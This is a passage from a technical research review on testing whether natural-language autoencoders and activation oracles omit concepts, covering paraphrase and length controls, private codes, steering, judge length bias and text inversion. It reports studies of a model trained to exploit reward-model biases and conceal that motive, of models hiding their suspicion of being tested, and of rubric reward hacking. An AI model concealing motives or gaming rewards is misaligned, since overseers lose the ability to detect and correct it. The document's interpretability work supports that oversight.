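The append test is likely to work worst for concepts that the verbalizer always omits. The reconstructor learns from the verbalizer's explanations, so if they never mention that the target model suspects it is being tested, the reconstructor can't learn from them how such a statement should change the vector. The warm start probably doesn't teach this either, because none of the feature types suggested in the warm-start prompt concerns the target model's own beliefs.

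The append test is more useful when averaged over many activations. If the correct sentence won 60% of comparisons across 400 independent activations, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish the result from chance. That would be evidence that the explanations tend to underreport the concept, but it wouldn't show which explanations omitted it.

### Rewording the explanation

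An explanation can also encode a concept in a form that the reconstructor can use but a human can't. The concept then contributes to the reconstruction score even though a reader wouldn't find it in the explanation. Paraphrasing or translating the explanation tests for this, because it should keep the plain meaning but destroy any code that depends on the exact wording.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found only small drops in FVE when they shuffled the bullet points, paraphrased the text or translated it into French, and the drops did not grow during training. The drops were much larger when they condensed the whole explanation to two or three sentences or removed contradictory claims. Both of these edits remove information, so the larger drops don't show that the text contains a code.

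Dingeto's results on the Qwen-2.5-7B NLA were similar. Paraphrasing the text kept 89% of the score, substituting synonyms kept 83%, shuffling the words kept 37%, and masking the content words kept 4%. The reconstructor mostly relies on the general meaning of the text.

Denamganaï had expected the explanations to be in a private dialect, because models trained together can settle on conventions that outsiders don't share, but this prediction failed too. When another model reworded the explanations without changing their meaning, the median damage to reconstruction was 2.1% of the damage from substituting another activation's explanation. But about 5% of the rewrites did more than a quarter as much damage as the substitution, and nothing in the text showed which ones.

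These results make it unlikely that a code carries most of the information, but they don't rule out a code for one small concept. A paraphrase that loses 11% of the score could easily have lost a concept that contributed less than 1%.

### Private codes and an independent reconstructor

Private codes appeared in Dingeto's synthetic experiments. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The verbalizer wrote that she was at the market, was carrying a mirror and would later paint. The explanation scored 0.94 even though all three details were false. Flipping each of them lowered the score by 0.10, 0.11 and 0.14, while flipping the correct name "Mia" lowered it by only 0.01.

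The story mentions Mia's activity only after the point where Dingeto took the activation, so the activation can't encode it. The word "paint" must have helped the reconstructor in some other way. The verbalizer and reconstructor were apparently using it as a code for something other than its English meaning. Such codes emerged in all five runs with standard training. In the affected categories, the share of grounded claims exceeded the share of true claims by 30 to 80 percentage points.

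To check whether these were private conventions, Dingeto trained another reconstructor that had never received this verbalizer's explanations. With the new reconstructor, the share of grounded claims in the coded categories fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, and the overall score fell by 0.17 to 0.38. True claims stayed grounded, but they should have lost grounding too if the new reconstructor were simply worse.

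A drop like this shows that the original score partly reflected information that other readers can't get from the explanation, but it doesn't identify that information. An explanation could also omit a concept without causing a drop, because both reconstructors could rebuild most of the activation without that concept.

The synthetic setting probably encourages codes. The target models were small, the vocabularies were fixed, and the verbalizer named a value for every category even when it lacked the information. But Dingeto also found grounded false claims with the pretrained model Pythia-160M. At a threshold of 0.02, 48% of the words the verbalizer attributed to the text were grounded, but only 6% were correct. In the synthetic models, the codes disappeared when Dingeto trained the target model to keep the relevant facts decodable.

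### Steering with an edited explanation

An edited explanation can also be used to steer the target model, which tests whether its wording corresponds to something that affects behaviour. In the rabbit-to-mouse experiment, which succeeded about half the time, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rescaled the difference $\Delta$ between the two rebuilt vectors before adding it to the activation:

$$h \leftarrow h+\alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

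Rabbit endings disappeared once $\alpha$ reached 0.5, which makes the added vector half as long as the activation. Some of the resulting lines were odd or incoherent. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6. On Claude Haiku 3.5, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" when the NLA read the layer where earlier work had located the rhyme planning. An edit may therefore fail only because the tester chose the wrong layer.

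In a second experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained code that rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and steered the model with the difference. It then gave odd numbers more often than when steered with a random vector. The edit didn't mention odd numbers as the desired output, so it did more than promote a particular word. But the behaviour was fragile and apparently did not replicate on the public version of the model.

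Steering can't detect an omission. The original activation presumably didn't encode a mouse, but adding the mouse direction still made the model write about one. Similarly, a tester could append "the model suspects a test" to an explanation, steer with the resulting direction and make the model behave more suspiciously, even if it had suspected nothing before. The experiment would show that the reconstructor can turn the sentence into an effective direction, but not that the original activation contained that direction.

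That direction could still help measure the original activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest training reconstructors to produce probes from written descriptions. These probes would test whether a concept is present without a new labelled dataset for each concept, but they would need the same controls as any other probe.

### Whether reconstruction rewards the right information

The best argument for using reconstruction scores is that explanations become more informative as the scores improve. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs for three Claude models on five tasks with known answers, and performance rose during training. Some gains were small, such as the Opus 4.6 NLA's improvement from 83% to 86% on classification.

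Lek and colleagues found larger gains on questions that need specific information, such as who lent a book to whom. After the warm start, a matching explanation made the correct answer about two to three times as likely as an explanation of a similar text with a different answer did. Within a few hundred training updates, the ratio rose to about three to eleven. But false claims and writing defects also increased as FVE rose. An index of these two problems correlated with FVE at 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus, another open model.

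Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction rewards the wrong kind of information. In their example, an explanation states that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the activation, and the second describes its role. If the first part is enough to rebuild the vector, the verbalizer can omit the second without lowering the reconstruction score. It could also replace the second part with a false description, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, as long as the reconstructor still produces a similar vector.

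Šekrst and Geld interpret the deletion results in the same way. True claims may help reconstruction because they tend to be close in meaning to the source text, which would also explain why related false claims help more than unrelated ones. The deletion test covered only claims about the input, so it didn't show whether correct descriptions of the model's goals or beliefs improve reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld accept that the reward edit changed the model's behaviour, but note that the affected state could be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs instead of a belief about rewards.

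Their argument about what the objective guarantees is persuasive, but reconstruction training can still lead explanations to reveal information about a model's motives. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied an NLA to a version of Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in the reward model, the model that scores its answers during training, and to conceal this. In explanations for nine prompts, terms related to this hidden motive generally became more common during NLA training, even though the NLA's training data contained none of the documents that had taught the model about these biases.

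Mentions of the reward-model terms spiked about halfway through training, for reasons the researchers could not identify, and later fell. The spike may be noise from counting words, but it may also mean that an NLA can stop reporting a concept as training continues. NLAs trained on a later layer never mentioned the reward-model terms, although they often named individual biases.

FVE is also a poor way to compare NLAs for different models. Of the three Claude NLAs, the one for Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE throughout but performed best on four of the five tasks. To find out whether further training makes an NLA more or less likely to omit a concept, a tester has to measure that concept's mention rate at each checkpoint, using activations known to encode it.

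## Separating omission from length

A longer explanation has more chances to mention a concept, so it usually has a lower omission rate than a shorter one, even if both convey the same amount about the activation. A tester who compares two verbalizers, or one verbalizer before and after a change in training, has to control for length before drawing conclusions about omission.

### How extra claims lower the omission rate

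Suppose each claim in an explanation has a probability $q$ of hitting the concept by luck, independently of the other claims. The chance that an explanation with $n$ claims contains at least one lucky mention is then

$$F = 1-(1-q)^n$$

If $q$ is 2%, the false-mention rate $F$ is 9.6% for five claims, 18.3% for ten and 63.6% for fifty. These figures assume that claims are independent, but real claims aren't, because those in one explanation tend to share a topic. A tester should therefore measure $F$ on activations that don't encode the concept instead of calculating it.

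One sentence can contain several of these chances. *Some observations about NLA explanations*, a forum post about an NLA for Gemma 3 12B, quotes an explanation that lists "elements", "aspects", "content", "ones" and "core premise" as possible continuations of the text.

In this invented example, a short explainer writes five claims per activation and a long one writes ten. Both explain the same 400 activations, of which 200 encode a concept and 200 don't.

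| | Short explainer | Long explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions, concept present | 79 of 200 (39.5%) | 91 of 200 (45.5%) |
| Mentions, concept absent | 19 of 200 (9.5%) | 37 of 200 (18.5%) |
| Omission rate | 60.5% | 54.5% |
| Guess-corrected mention rate | 33% | 33% |

The last row comes from the formula $(H-F)/(1-F)$:

$$\frac{0.395-0.095}{1-0.095}\approx 0.33 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.455-0.185}{1-0.185}\approx 0.33$$

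The long explainer's omission rate is six percentage points lower than the short explainer's, but its extra claims added 12 mentions where the concept was present and 18 where it was absent. Adding five claims from explanations of unrelated activations to each of the short explainer's texts would have the same effect, raising the short explainer's mention rate from 39.5% to about 45%.

The equal corrected rates don't prove that the two explainers are equally good. With 200 activations in each group, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points for the short explainer and 10 for the long one. The margin for the difference is about 13 points, assuming the two sets of results are independent.

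### What the correction assumes

The guess-corrected rate assumes that reading a concept is all or nothing. With probability $p$, the explainer reads the concept from the activation and mentions it. Otherwise, it mentions the concept by luck, exactly as often as it would if the concept were absent:

$$H = p + (1-p)F$$

Solving for $p$ gives the corrected rate. The assumption can fail in two ways, and both can make longer explanations look better than they are.

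Lucky mentions may be more common when the concept is present. Texts that make a model suspect it is being tested are often about exams or benchmarks, so an explainer that conveys only the topic may mention a test anyway. Suppose an explainer never detects the suspicion, but each claim has a 5% chance of mentioning a test when the suspicion is present and a 2% chance when it is absent. The corrected rate should be zero, but it is 14% with five claims and 27% with ten. The remedy is to choose activations with and without the concept from texts on the same topics.

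The evidence for a concept may also be a matter of degree. An explainer might have a weak indication of the suspicion and mention it only if the indication exceeds some threshold. A longer explanation has room for weaker indications, so the threshold falls and both $H$ and $F$ rise. The standard measure for this situation is $d'$ from signal detection theory. If $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, then

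$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H)-\Phi^{-1}(F)$$

In the example, $d'$ is 1.04 for the short explainer and 0.78 for the long one, so by this measure the long explainer is worse at telling the two groups apart. If the long explainer had also had a $d'$ of 1.04 while making false mentions 18.5% of the time, it would have mentioned the concept in 56% of the cases where the concept was present. Its guess-corrected rate would then have been 46%, well above 33%, even though it would have differed from the short explainer only in its threshold.

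A single pair of rates can't show which assumption is right, but measurements at several lengths can help. If reading is all or nothing and $p$ stays the same, plotting $H$ against $F$ gives a straight line that ends where both equal 1. If the evidence is graded, the points follow a curve. A tester should report $H$ and $F$ alongside any corrected rate so readers can apply the other correction.

### Judges that favour longer text

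The judge that decides whether an explanation mentions the concept may respond to length as well. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five model judges 50 pairs of answers in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better, so an unbiased judge should have declared a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one:

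| Judge | Bias towards the longer answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 |

In 25 other pairs, the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one. All five judges preferred the complete answer in 88% to 100% of these pairs, so even the judges without a general bias towards length preferred longer answers when the extra length added something. All five models are now old, so a tester should measure the bias of the judge they use.

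These judges chose the better of two answers, whereas a judge in an omission test decides whether one concept appears in one text. Rubric scoring is closer to that task. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes rubric items that require something to be present in the response from items that require something to be absent. As a model trained against such rubrics, its average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Longer responses met more items of the first kind, but length was almost unrelated to whether they met items of the second kind. The result is correlational, and the longer responses may have contained more of what the rubric asked for. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared answers to the same medical question scored by the same judge. Answers twice as long scored 0.59 higher on the rubric in one dataset and between 0.68 and 1.23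 higher in another.

Length can also make a judge less accurate without biasing it in either direction. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) split outputs from six datasets into quarters by length and measured the accuracy of four judges in each quarter. On three datasets, accuracy was generally lower for longer outputs, but on one of the others some judges did better on longer outputs.

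The guess-corrected rate removes the judge's false positives, which $F$ already includes, provided the judge makes them equally often when the concept is present. It doesn't restore mentions that the judge overlooks in a long text. To measure these misses, a tester can insert one clear statement of the concept at different positions in explanations of different lengths and count how often the judge finds it. Running the judge on the same explanations without the statement gives the false-positive rate, as long as they don't already mention the concept.

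Judging each claim separately keeps the amount of text the judge reads roughly constant, but it misses hints spread over several claims. In the earlier quiz example, neither "objects in the night sky" nor "pulls the tides" identifies the moon as clearly as the whole description does.

Formatting should also be the same for all the explanations. Four of Soumik's five judges strongly preferred answers in markdown to the same content in plain prose, with bias scores from +0.40 to +0.76. The warm-start summaries of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have short paragraphs with bold headings, and their NLAs keep this style, while an oracle's answer may be a single plain sentence. The markup is easy to remove before judging.

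### Cutting a finished explanation

The simplest way to make two explanations equally long is to cut the longer one after a fixed number of tokens. This removes its extra chances to mention a concept by luck, but it also removes the same kind of content every time. Trained verbalizers keep the order of the warm-start summaries, so truncation first deletes the closing paragraph, which is about the last token.

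*Some observations about NLA explanations* studies explanations generated for 20,000 random tokens of ordinary text and 20,000 tokens of chat. Almost all of those the author read had three parts: a description of the document, a quotation from the surrounding text with a comment, and an account of the current token and what might follow it. Deleting the third part increased the reconstruction error much more than deleting both of the others.

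A concept such as a planned rhyme concerns what the model is about to write, so it may well appear near the end of the explanation. A tester who cuts off the end would then blame the verbalizer for an omission that the cut created. Cutting the beginning instead removes the topic and genre. A cut in the middle of a sentence can also change its meaning, for instance by shortening "the model suspects a test is unlikely" to "the model suspects a test".

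A better method is to split the explanation into claims and keep a random selection. If $k$ of $n$ claims mention the concept and the tester keeps $m$ of them, the chance that at least one mention survives is

$$1-\binom{n-k}{m}\bigg/\binom{n}{m}$$

If the tester keeps a random five of an explanation's ten claims, one mention of the concept among the ten counts as 0.5 and two count as 0.78. The formula averages over every possible sample of five, so no part of the text is at a systematic disadvantage and the tester doesn't have to draw any samples. The method assumes that each claim makes sense alone.

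In the worked example, this method gives a different result from the correction for guessing. Suppose that whenever the long explainer reads the concept, it states it in only one of its ten claims. Cutting its explanations to five claims would remove half of those statements, so its corrected rate would fall from 33% to about 17%, compared with 33% for the short explainer. The long explainer reads the concept as often as the short one but uses twice as many claims to report it. That matters to an auditor with limited reading time, but it isn't evidence of a readout gap.

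A random selection of claims also differs from what the verbalizer would have written under a shorter limit. A verbalizer trained to write five claims might always keep the concept or always drop it, and the only way to find out which is to train one.

### Limiting length during training

A token cap at generation works like truncation if the verbalizer never trained with that cap, because it will write as usual until the program stops it. A verbalizer trained with the cap could learn to fit the important content within it. Published NLAs use different caps. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues allow just under 500 tokens, while Bazzani and Mossing allow 150. Their NLAs also explain different target models, so comparing their omission rates wouldn't isolate the effect of the cap.

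The tester can ask an activation oracle for an answer of a certain length. An NLA verbalizer always receives the same prompt during training, so asking it for two snippets instead of four or five may produce unreliable text.

Developers can also penalise every token during reinforcement learning. A 2026 forum study did this with Qwen3-8B NLAs, using the same warm start and 250 training steps for each of several penalties. The reward for an explanation of $T$ tokens was the reconstruction reward minus $\lambda T$:

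| Penalty per token ($\lambda$) | Change in length | Change in FVE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 28% shorter | +0.007 |
| 0.002 | about 40% shorter | −0.015 |

The changes are relative to an NLA trained without a penalty. Stronger penalties lowered the FVE below its value after the warm start. At the strongest penalty, 0.03, the explanations were usually a few words that repeated the end of the input, and occasionally they were empty.

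The study shows that an explanation can become much shorter with almost no loss in reconstruction, but not whether concepts disappeared. The experimenter measured length and FVE and read some samples, without scoring mention rates, the accuracy of claims or performance on any task. Some of the reduction in length came from terser wording, and the experimenter couldn't say how much came from leaving information out. In smaller tests that continued training Anthropic's released NLAs with a penalty, the new explanations tended to look like cut-down versions of the old ones, which could mean either shorter phrasing or fewer concepts.

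A calculation suggests that some concepts would be at risk of omission. A statement of $t$ tokens is worth including only if it reduces the squared error by more than $\lambda t$. At the 0.002 penalty, a ten-token statement must reduce the error by more than 0.02. If the total variance is 0.5, as in the earlier examples, that is 4% of the variance, while the model's suspicion of a test accounted for 1%. Even at the 0.001 penalty, omitting the suspicion would increase the reward. The study's reward may use a different scale, though, and 250 steps may not have been enough for the effect to appear, since the explanations were still getting shorter at both mild penalties when training stopped.

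Other researchers could measure the omissions using syvb's collection *NLA length penalty*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which contains trained verbalizers and reconstructors and about 7,000 rows of completions. They could run the verbalizers on activations with injected concepts and see which concepts each length penalty removes from the explanations.

Evidence is mixed from chains of thought, where developers penalise length to save computation. One worry is that this teaches models to leave out information that would be useful to a monitor. *Side effects of length penalty in RL* reports a short project that trained Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B on mathematics with a length penalty. Contrary to earlier work, the models' reasoning became more faithful on multiple-choice questions with hints, though the models took more shortcuts in other ways. The result doesn't carry over directly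 to NLAs, because a model uses its chain of thought to reach an answer and may need to keep the relevant steps.

A possible improvement is a "Matryoshka" NLA, whose explanations would begin with what matters most for reconstruction and then add finer details. Truncating such an explanation would remove the content least important for reconstruction instead of the last-token feature. But a concept like test awareness could still come near the end if it contributes little to reconstruction.

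### Padding and rewriting

A tester can lengthen the short explanation instead of shortening the long one, by adding neutral filler such as "The text is in English" until both have the same number of tokens. The filler adds no information about the concept, so if the judge's verdict changes, the cause is bias in the judge. Padding can therefore reveal judge bias, but it can't show what the explainer would have added to the short explanation with more room.

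Padding an explanation with claims from other explanations shows, as in the worked example, how many mentions the extra length would produce by chance. If the second half of a long explanation produces no more correct mentions than the same number of borrowed claims, that half adds nothing about this concept. The borrowed claims should come from texts on the same topic, because otherwise the comparison again underestimates how many mentions occur by chance.

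Padded explanations are unsuitable for reconstruction tests. *Some observations about NLA explanations* reports that replacing paragraphs with fixed ones from a randomly chosen explanation was consistently worse for reconstruction than deleting them. The reconstructor treats padding as information about the activation, so a padded explanation may score badly for reasons unrelated to what it omits.

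A tester can also use a model to rewrite every explanation to the same length. Shortening an explanation may remove a concept that seems minor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' summaries of two or three sentences lost much of the FVE, so shortening can discard a lot of information. Lengthening an explanation may spell out an inference that the original only suggested, which would turn an omission into a mention. Testers can estimate these errors by rewriting explanations that are known to contain or lack the concept.

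*JudgmentBench* (2026) faced this problem when it tried to separate length from quality in human preferences. In its original comparisons, the better text was also the longer one 99.3% of the time. The researchers regenerated texts to a requested word count, within 2%, so that the length difference was reversed, and asked the same people to judge again. If a share $b$ chose the better text before the reversal and a share $a$ chose it afterwards, the parts associated with length and with everything else are

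$$L=\frac{b-a}{2} \qquad\qquad Q=\frac{a+b-1}{2}$$

If 67% chose the better text before the reversal and 57% afterwards, $L$ would be 5 points and $Q$ would be 12. *JudgmentBench* cautions that $L$ isn't a pure measure of length bias, since longer texts may contain more useful analysis and regenerating a text may change its quality. The same caution applies to mention rates from rewritten explanations.

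### Matching claims and adjusting for length

Explanations with the same number of tokens can contain different numbers of claims. A terse verbalizer can fit ten claims into the space where another fits five, which gives it more chances to mention a concept by luck. Matching the number of claims corresponds more closely to the chance-mention formula than matching the number of tokens.

But the result depends on how the tester counts claims. "A playful children's verse about a rabbit" could be one claim or three, and a list of five possible next words could be one claim or five. For a test of lucky mentions, the list should count as five. The tester also has to keep claims that nobody can verify. Bazzani and Mossing's accuracy score leaves these out, along with claims about what comes next. In an omission test, the unverifiable claims would probably include statements about the model's beliefs,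 which are often what an auditor wants.

Matching can also mean selecting pairs of explanations that happen to have similar lengths. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes one version, AdapAlpaca, which matches the lengths of test and reference answers. Selection doesn't change the texts, but the resulting sample may be unusual. If one explainer normally writes five claims and the other ten, the matched pairs will contain the first explainer's longest texts and the second's shortest. These may come from activations with unusually rich or simple content.

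Regression keeps all the data and estimates the effect of length statistically. The best-known method is *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), which corrects the results when a judge model compares a model's answers with a baseline's. It fits a logistic regression with one term for the two models, one for the difference in length and one for the difficulty of the instruction. It then removes the length term and recalculates how often the model wins. A similar regression for omission tests would be

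$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{mention}) = \alpha_v+\beta_v c+\gamma\log n+\delta\,c\log n$$

where $v$ is the verbalizer, $n$ is the number of claims, and $c$ is 1 if the activation encodes the concept and 0 if it doesn't. The coefficient $\gamma$ captures how length affects lucky mentions, and $\delta$ lets length have a different effect when the concept is present. The tester compares $\beta_v$ between verbalizers.

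This works only if the lengths overlap. In the worked example, one explainer always writes five claims and the other always writes ten, so no regression can separate the effect of length from the difference between the explainers. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for overlap. One of the models the paper examined wrote 1,883 characters more on average than the model it started from, so the length-controlled result may have been inaccurate. The paper suggests prompting models for shorter or longer answers in such cases.

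Regression also assumes a form for the relationship. The logistic version treats evidence as graded, so it can disagree with the guess-corrected rate. Some medical benchmarks use a straight line instead. According to *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), the adjustment for HealthBench Professional subtracts 2.9 points out of 100 for every 1,000 characters above 2,000 and adds the same amount for every 1,000 below. The related HealthBench Hard uses 7.8 points. If the slope differs that much between two sets of medical questions, a tester shouldn't apply a slope from one set of concepts to another. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) estimates its own slope but replaces negative values with zero, so it would make no correction if longer answers scored worse.

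A more serious problem is that an explanation can be longer because the verbalizer found more concepts. If a verbalizer writes one claim for each concept it finds, a better verbalizer will write more claims, and adjusting for length will remove part of its real advantage.

Comparing texts of similar length and controlling for word count in a regression can together reveal effects that may be due to length. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) tested whether a detailed specification of a patient's thinking improved case descriptions written by a language model. Among descriptions of nearly equal length, the specification's effects on two ratings remained large, at 0.72 and 0.53 standard deviations. In a regression on 15,000 descriptions, more than 92% of both effects remained after controlling for word count. The effect on a third rating, the patient's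 sense of current threat, fell from 0.27 to 0.03 once lengths matched, so length may have accounted for nearly all of it.

### Measuring mentions at several budgets

The most informative control is to measure the guess-corrected mention rate at several lengths and plot it as a curve. A single matched length can favour either explainer, depending on where the tester sets it, and it doesn't show whether more room would help. The following invented results are for one verbalizer:

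| Concept | 5 claims | 10 claims | 20 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of the text | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Tone | 20% | 45% | 75% |
| Suspicion of a test | 3% | 4% | 4% |

Allowing longer explanations recovers most of the missing mentions of tone, so the short length limit explains much of that omission. Longer explanations still rarely mention the suspicion. If other methods have shown that the activations encode the suspicion, the verbalizer is failing to report it for some reason other than length.

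For budgets below the verbalizer's usual length, the tester can select claims at random. For larger budgets, they can pool several explanations of the same activation. Pooling also shows whether an auditor should read one long explanation or several short ones. In the worked example, two short explanations contain as many claims as one long one. If the two were independent, together they would have a corrected rate of 55%, compared with 33% for the long explanation. The true figure is probably lower, because repeated samples tend to miss the concept for the same activations.

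Each budget needs its own false-mention rate, measured by the same procedure on activations without the concept. The same method should be used to enforce the budget on both verbalizers, since random selection and retraining can produce different curves.

For most comparisons, the best choice is to select claims at random at several budgets. This requires no new training, treats every part of the text equally and doesn't depend on a model to rewrite anything. Results per token are also worth reporting, because an auditor has to pay for tokens and read them. Regression is a reasonable second analysis when the lengths overlap. The only direct way to test what a verbalizer would leave out under a tighter limit is to train verbalizers with different caps or penalties, ideally several times each. Simple truncation makes sense only if auditors will read the explanations that way.

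### What takes the concept's place

None of these controls can detect an omission from length alone, because an explainer that drops a concept usually replaces it with something else. Suppose two explanations each contain ten claims and share nine of them. The first explanation's remaining claim is that the model suspects it is being tested, and the second's is that the text has a formal register. The second explanation omits the suspicion but is just as long as the first.

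Training can produce this kind of replacement. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, two scores rose during the first 100 iterations of reinforcement learning and then declined. One measures whether explanations reveal how Qwen3-8B solved a mathematics problem, and the other whether they reveal the period in which a book was written. The reconstruction reward kept improving, and the length cap stayed at 150 tokens. They suggest that details more useful for reconstruction may have replaced details more useful for auditing. Comparing the lengths of early and late explanations wouldn't have revealed that loss.

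A tester can find out what replaced a concept by scoring explanations of the same length for a list of concepts. If mentions of the suspicion fall from 40% to 5% while quotations of the last few words rise from 60% to 95%, the quotations have probably replaced the suspicion. If the mention rates for all specific concepts fall, the explanations may have become vaguer, as happened when Bazzani and Mossing penalised false claims throughout training.

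Even when explanations are equally long, an omission may not be due to lack of space. A verbalizer lacks space if it can fit only one of two important concepts, but not if it fills its text with quotations from the input, which the auditor already has. If a 150-token explanation uses 60 tokens for such quotations, it has room for six more ten-token statements.

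## Confounds that remain when length is matched

Quotations from the input take up space and can also make an explanation look more complete than it is. A reader who sees a quoted exam question may conclude that the activation represents suspicion of a test, even if the verbalizer decoded no such concept from it. A verbalizer can also mention a concept because the topic suggests it, a question names it, or a related word prompts it. All of these mentions lower the measured omission rate, and matching the length of the explanations doesn't remove them.

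### Text inversion

An activation holds a lot of information about the text that produced it, so a verbalizer can recover part of that text and comment on it as any reader would, which is called text inversion. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) consider this a particular problem for oracles, because about 600,000 of the original oracles' million training examples train them to produce words near the activation. In their example, a text mentions modular arithmetic just before the model changes its mind, and the oracle answers that the model is uncertain about modular arithmetic. The oracle may have read the uncertainty from the activation, or recovered the nearby words and made a plausible remark about them.

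Whether this matters depends on the concept. If the concept is the topic of the text, recovering the text is a legitimate way to identify the concept, because the activation does encode the topic. If the concept is a conclusion that the target model might have reached, such as that it is being tested, the verbalizer could reach that conclusion independently from the recovered text. The explanation could then mention testing even if the target model had not reached that conclusion.

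The black-square test by Bazzani and Mossing requires the explanation to reveal whether the square changed the model's answer, which is a fact about the model. An earlier version by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues only requires it to reveal whether the squares mark the correct answers, which is a fact about the text.

Long verbatim quotations are one sign of text inversion. Bazzani and Mossing trained a variant NLA that reads activations from 12 consecutive positions. On average, its explanations shared a run of 11.2 tokens with the source text, compared with 2.8 for the baseline. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text reached an FVE of 0.64, against about 0.8 for the variant's full explanations, so quotation alone could account for much of the variant's score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found an even clearer sign in some oracles they had first trained to reproduce preceding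 tokens. After two or three million such examples, the oracles ignored the question in one test and tried to reproduce the text instead. But an explanation can also paraphrase the text, so a lack of quotations doesn't rule out text inversion.

### Comparing the verbalizer with a reader of the text

The simplest control is to give a language model the input text without the activation and ask it the same question. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, did this for two older methods. Patchscopes inserts an activation into the prompt of an unmodified model, while Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) fine-tunes a model to answer questions about activations, much like an oracle. The questions covered six kinds of fact, such as the currency of a country named in the text:

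| Average accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Same model, text only | 64% | 68% |

Li and colleagues checked whether text inversion could produce such scores. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations, applied it to the test inputs, and had an ordinary Llama model answer from the reconstructed text. Using all the activations in a layer, this method matched or beat LIT on four kinds of fact and was eight points behind on the other two. With a single activation, which is what an NLA reads, the results were mixed. The best version beat Patchscopes on currencies (44% against 31%) but did much worse at naming a star's constellation (at most 9% against 28%).

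These results show that the questions can be answered without activations, but not that the verbalizers ignored the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably score highly on all five of their own tasks, so they use the tasks only to compare NLAs with each other. The most informative concepts for testing whether explanations omit the model's own conclusions are those that a reader can't infer from the input text.

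An activation can carry information from anywhere earlier in the text, so the comparison is fair only if the reader is given all of that text. Jakkli and colleagues studied 2,300 points where Qwen3-32B changed course in its reasoning and the preceding text didn't make the reason obvious. About 10% of the oracle's answers were correct and specific, and about 5% remained after the researchers removed those that another model could give from the preceding text. In a separate baseline, a reader that was given only the tokens whose activations the oracle received got 0 of 181 cases right. When it was also given the user's prompt, it got 51 right.

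The oracle also needs enough activations. On a similar task with Qwen3-8B, Bauer and colleagues found that the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 from the last activation alone and 2.10 from the last 50. The second score was higher than Qwen3-8B's when it read the full text, so the oracle's advantage depended on how many activations it received.

Training can also make the comparison unfair. Li and colleagues count an answer as correct only if it appears within the first 20 tokens, which favours a verbalizer that has learned to answer briefly. So they also fine-tuned a copy of Llama on LIT's training questions, with text instead of activations. Testing an NLA requires a similar baseline, a model that learns to write the same summaries from the text alone.

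Another approach is to write questions that the text doesn't answer. Bauer and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a chain of thought in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. Training an oracle on these questions instead of the older set raised its score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. But a strong reader may still be able to predict the second part of an argument from the first.

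### Latent knowledge and stronger readers

In Bazzani and Mossing's tests of latent knowledge, the reader is Qwen3-8B, whose limited ability makes the comparison informative. With almost every wording of the question, it identified an author's age group, period or first language better from NLA explanations than from the document. If the verbalizer had only recovered pieces of the document, they should have helped Qwen3-8B less than the document itself. The explanations apparently state something that Qwen3-8B represents but doesn't use when asked.

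Two other factors could explain the advantage. Qwen received 32 to 64 explanations per document (eight from each of four to eight positions), each up to 150 tokens long, and the attribute may have been easier to find because it came up repeatedly. The verbalizer was also trained on summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a more capable model, and may have picked up Sonnet's tendency to mention a text's period or dialect. Fine-tuning Qwen on the same summaries, with the text as input, would test the second possibility.

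The method stops working when the reader is strong enough to infer the attribute from the document. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B when both read only the text, so explanations can add little to its accuracy. A stronger reader also makes it harder to tell whether an explanation states a concept or only supplies evidence for it. If an explanation quotes an old-fashioned phrase without mentioning a period, Opus may infer the century from the phrase, and a tester may conclude that the verbalizer stated it.

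Bazzani and Mossing expect these three attributes to work only for target models of roughly Qwen3-8B's ability. For another model, they recommend checking that the model can't reliably state the attribute when asked, and choosing a different attribute if it can. Fewer attributes will be suitable for stronger models. Injected concepts and secret words don't have this problem as long as the text gives no clue to them, because even a perfect reader would have to guess.

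### What the verbalizer already knows

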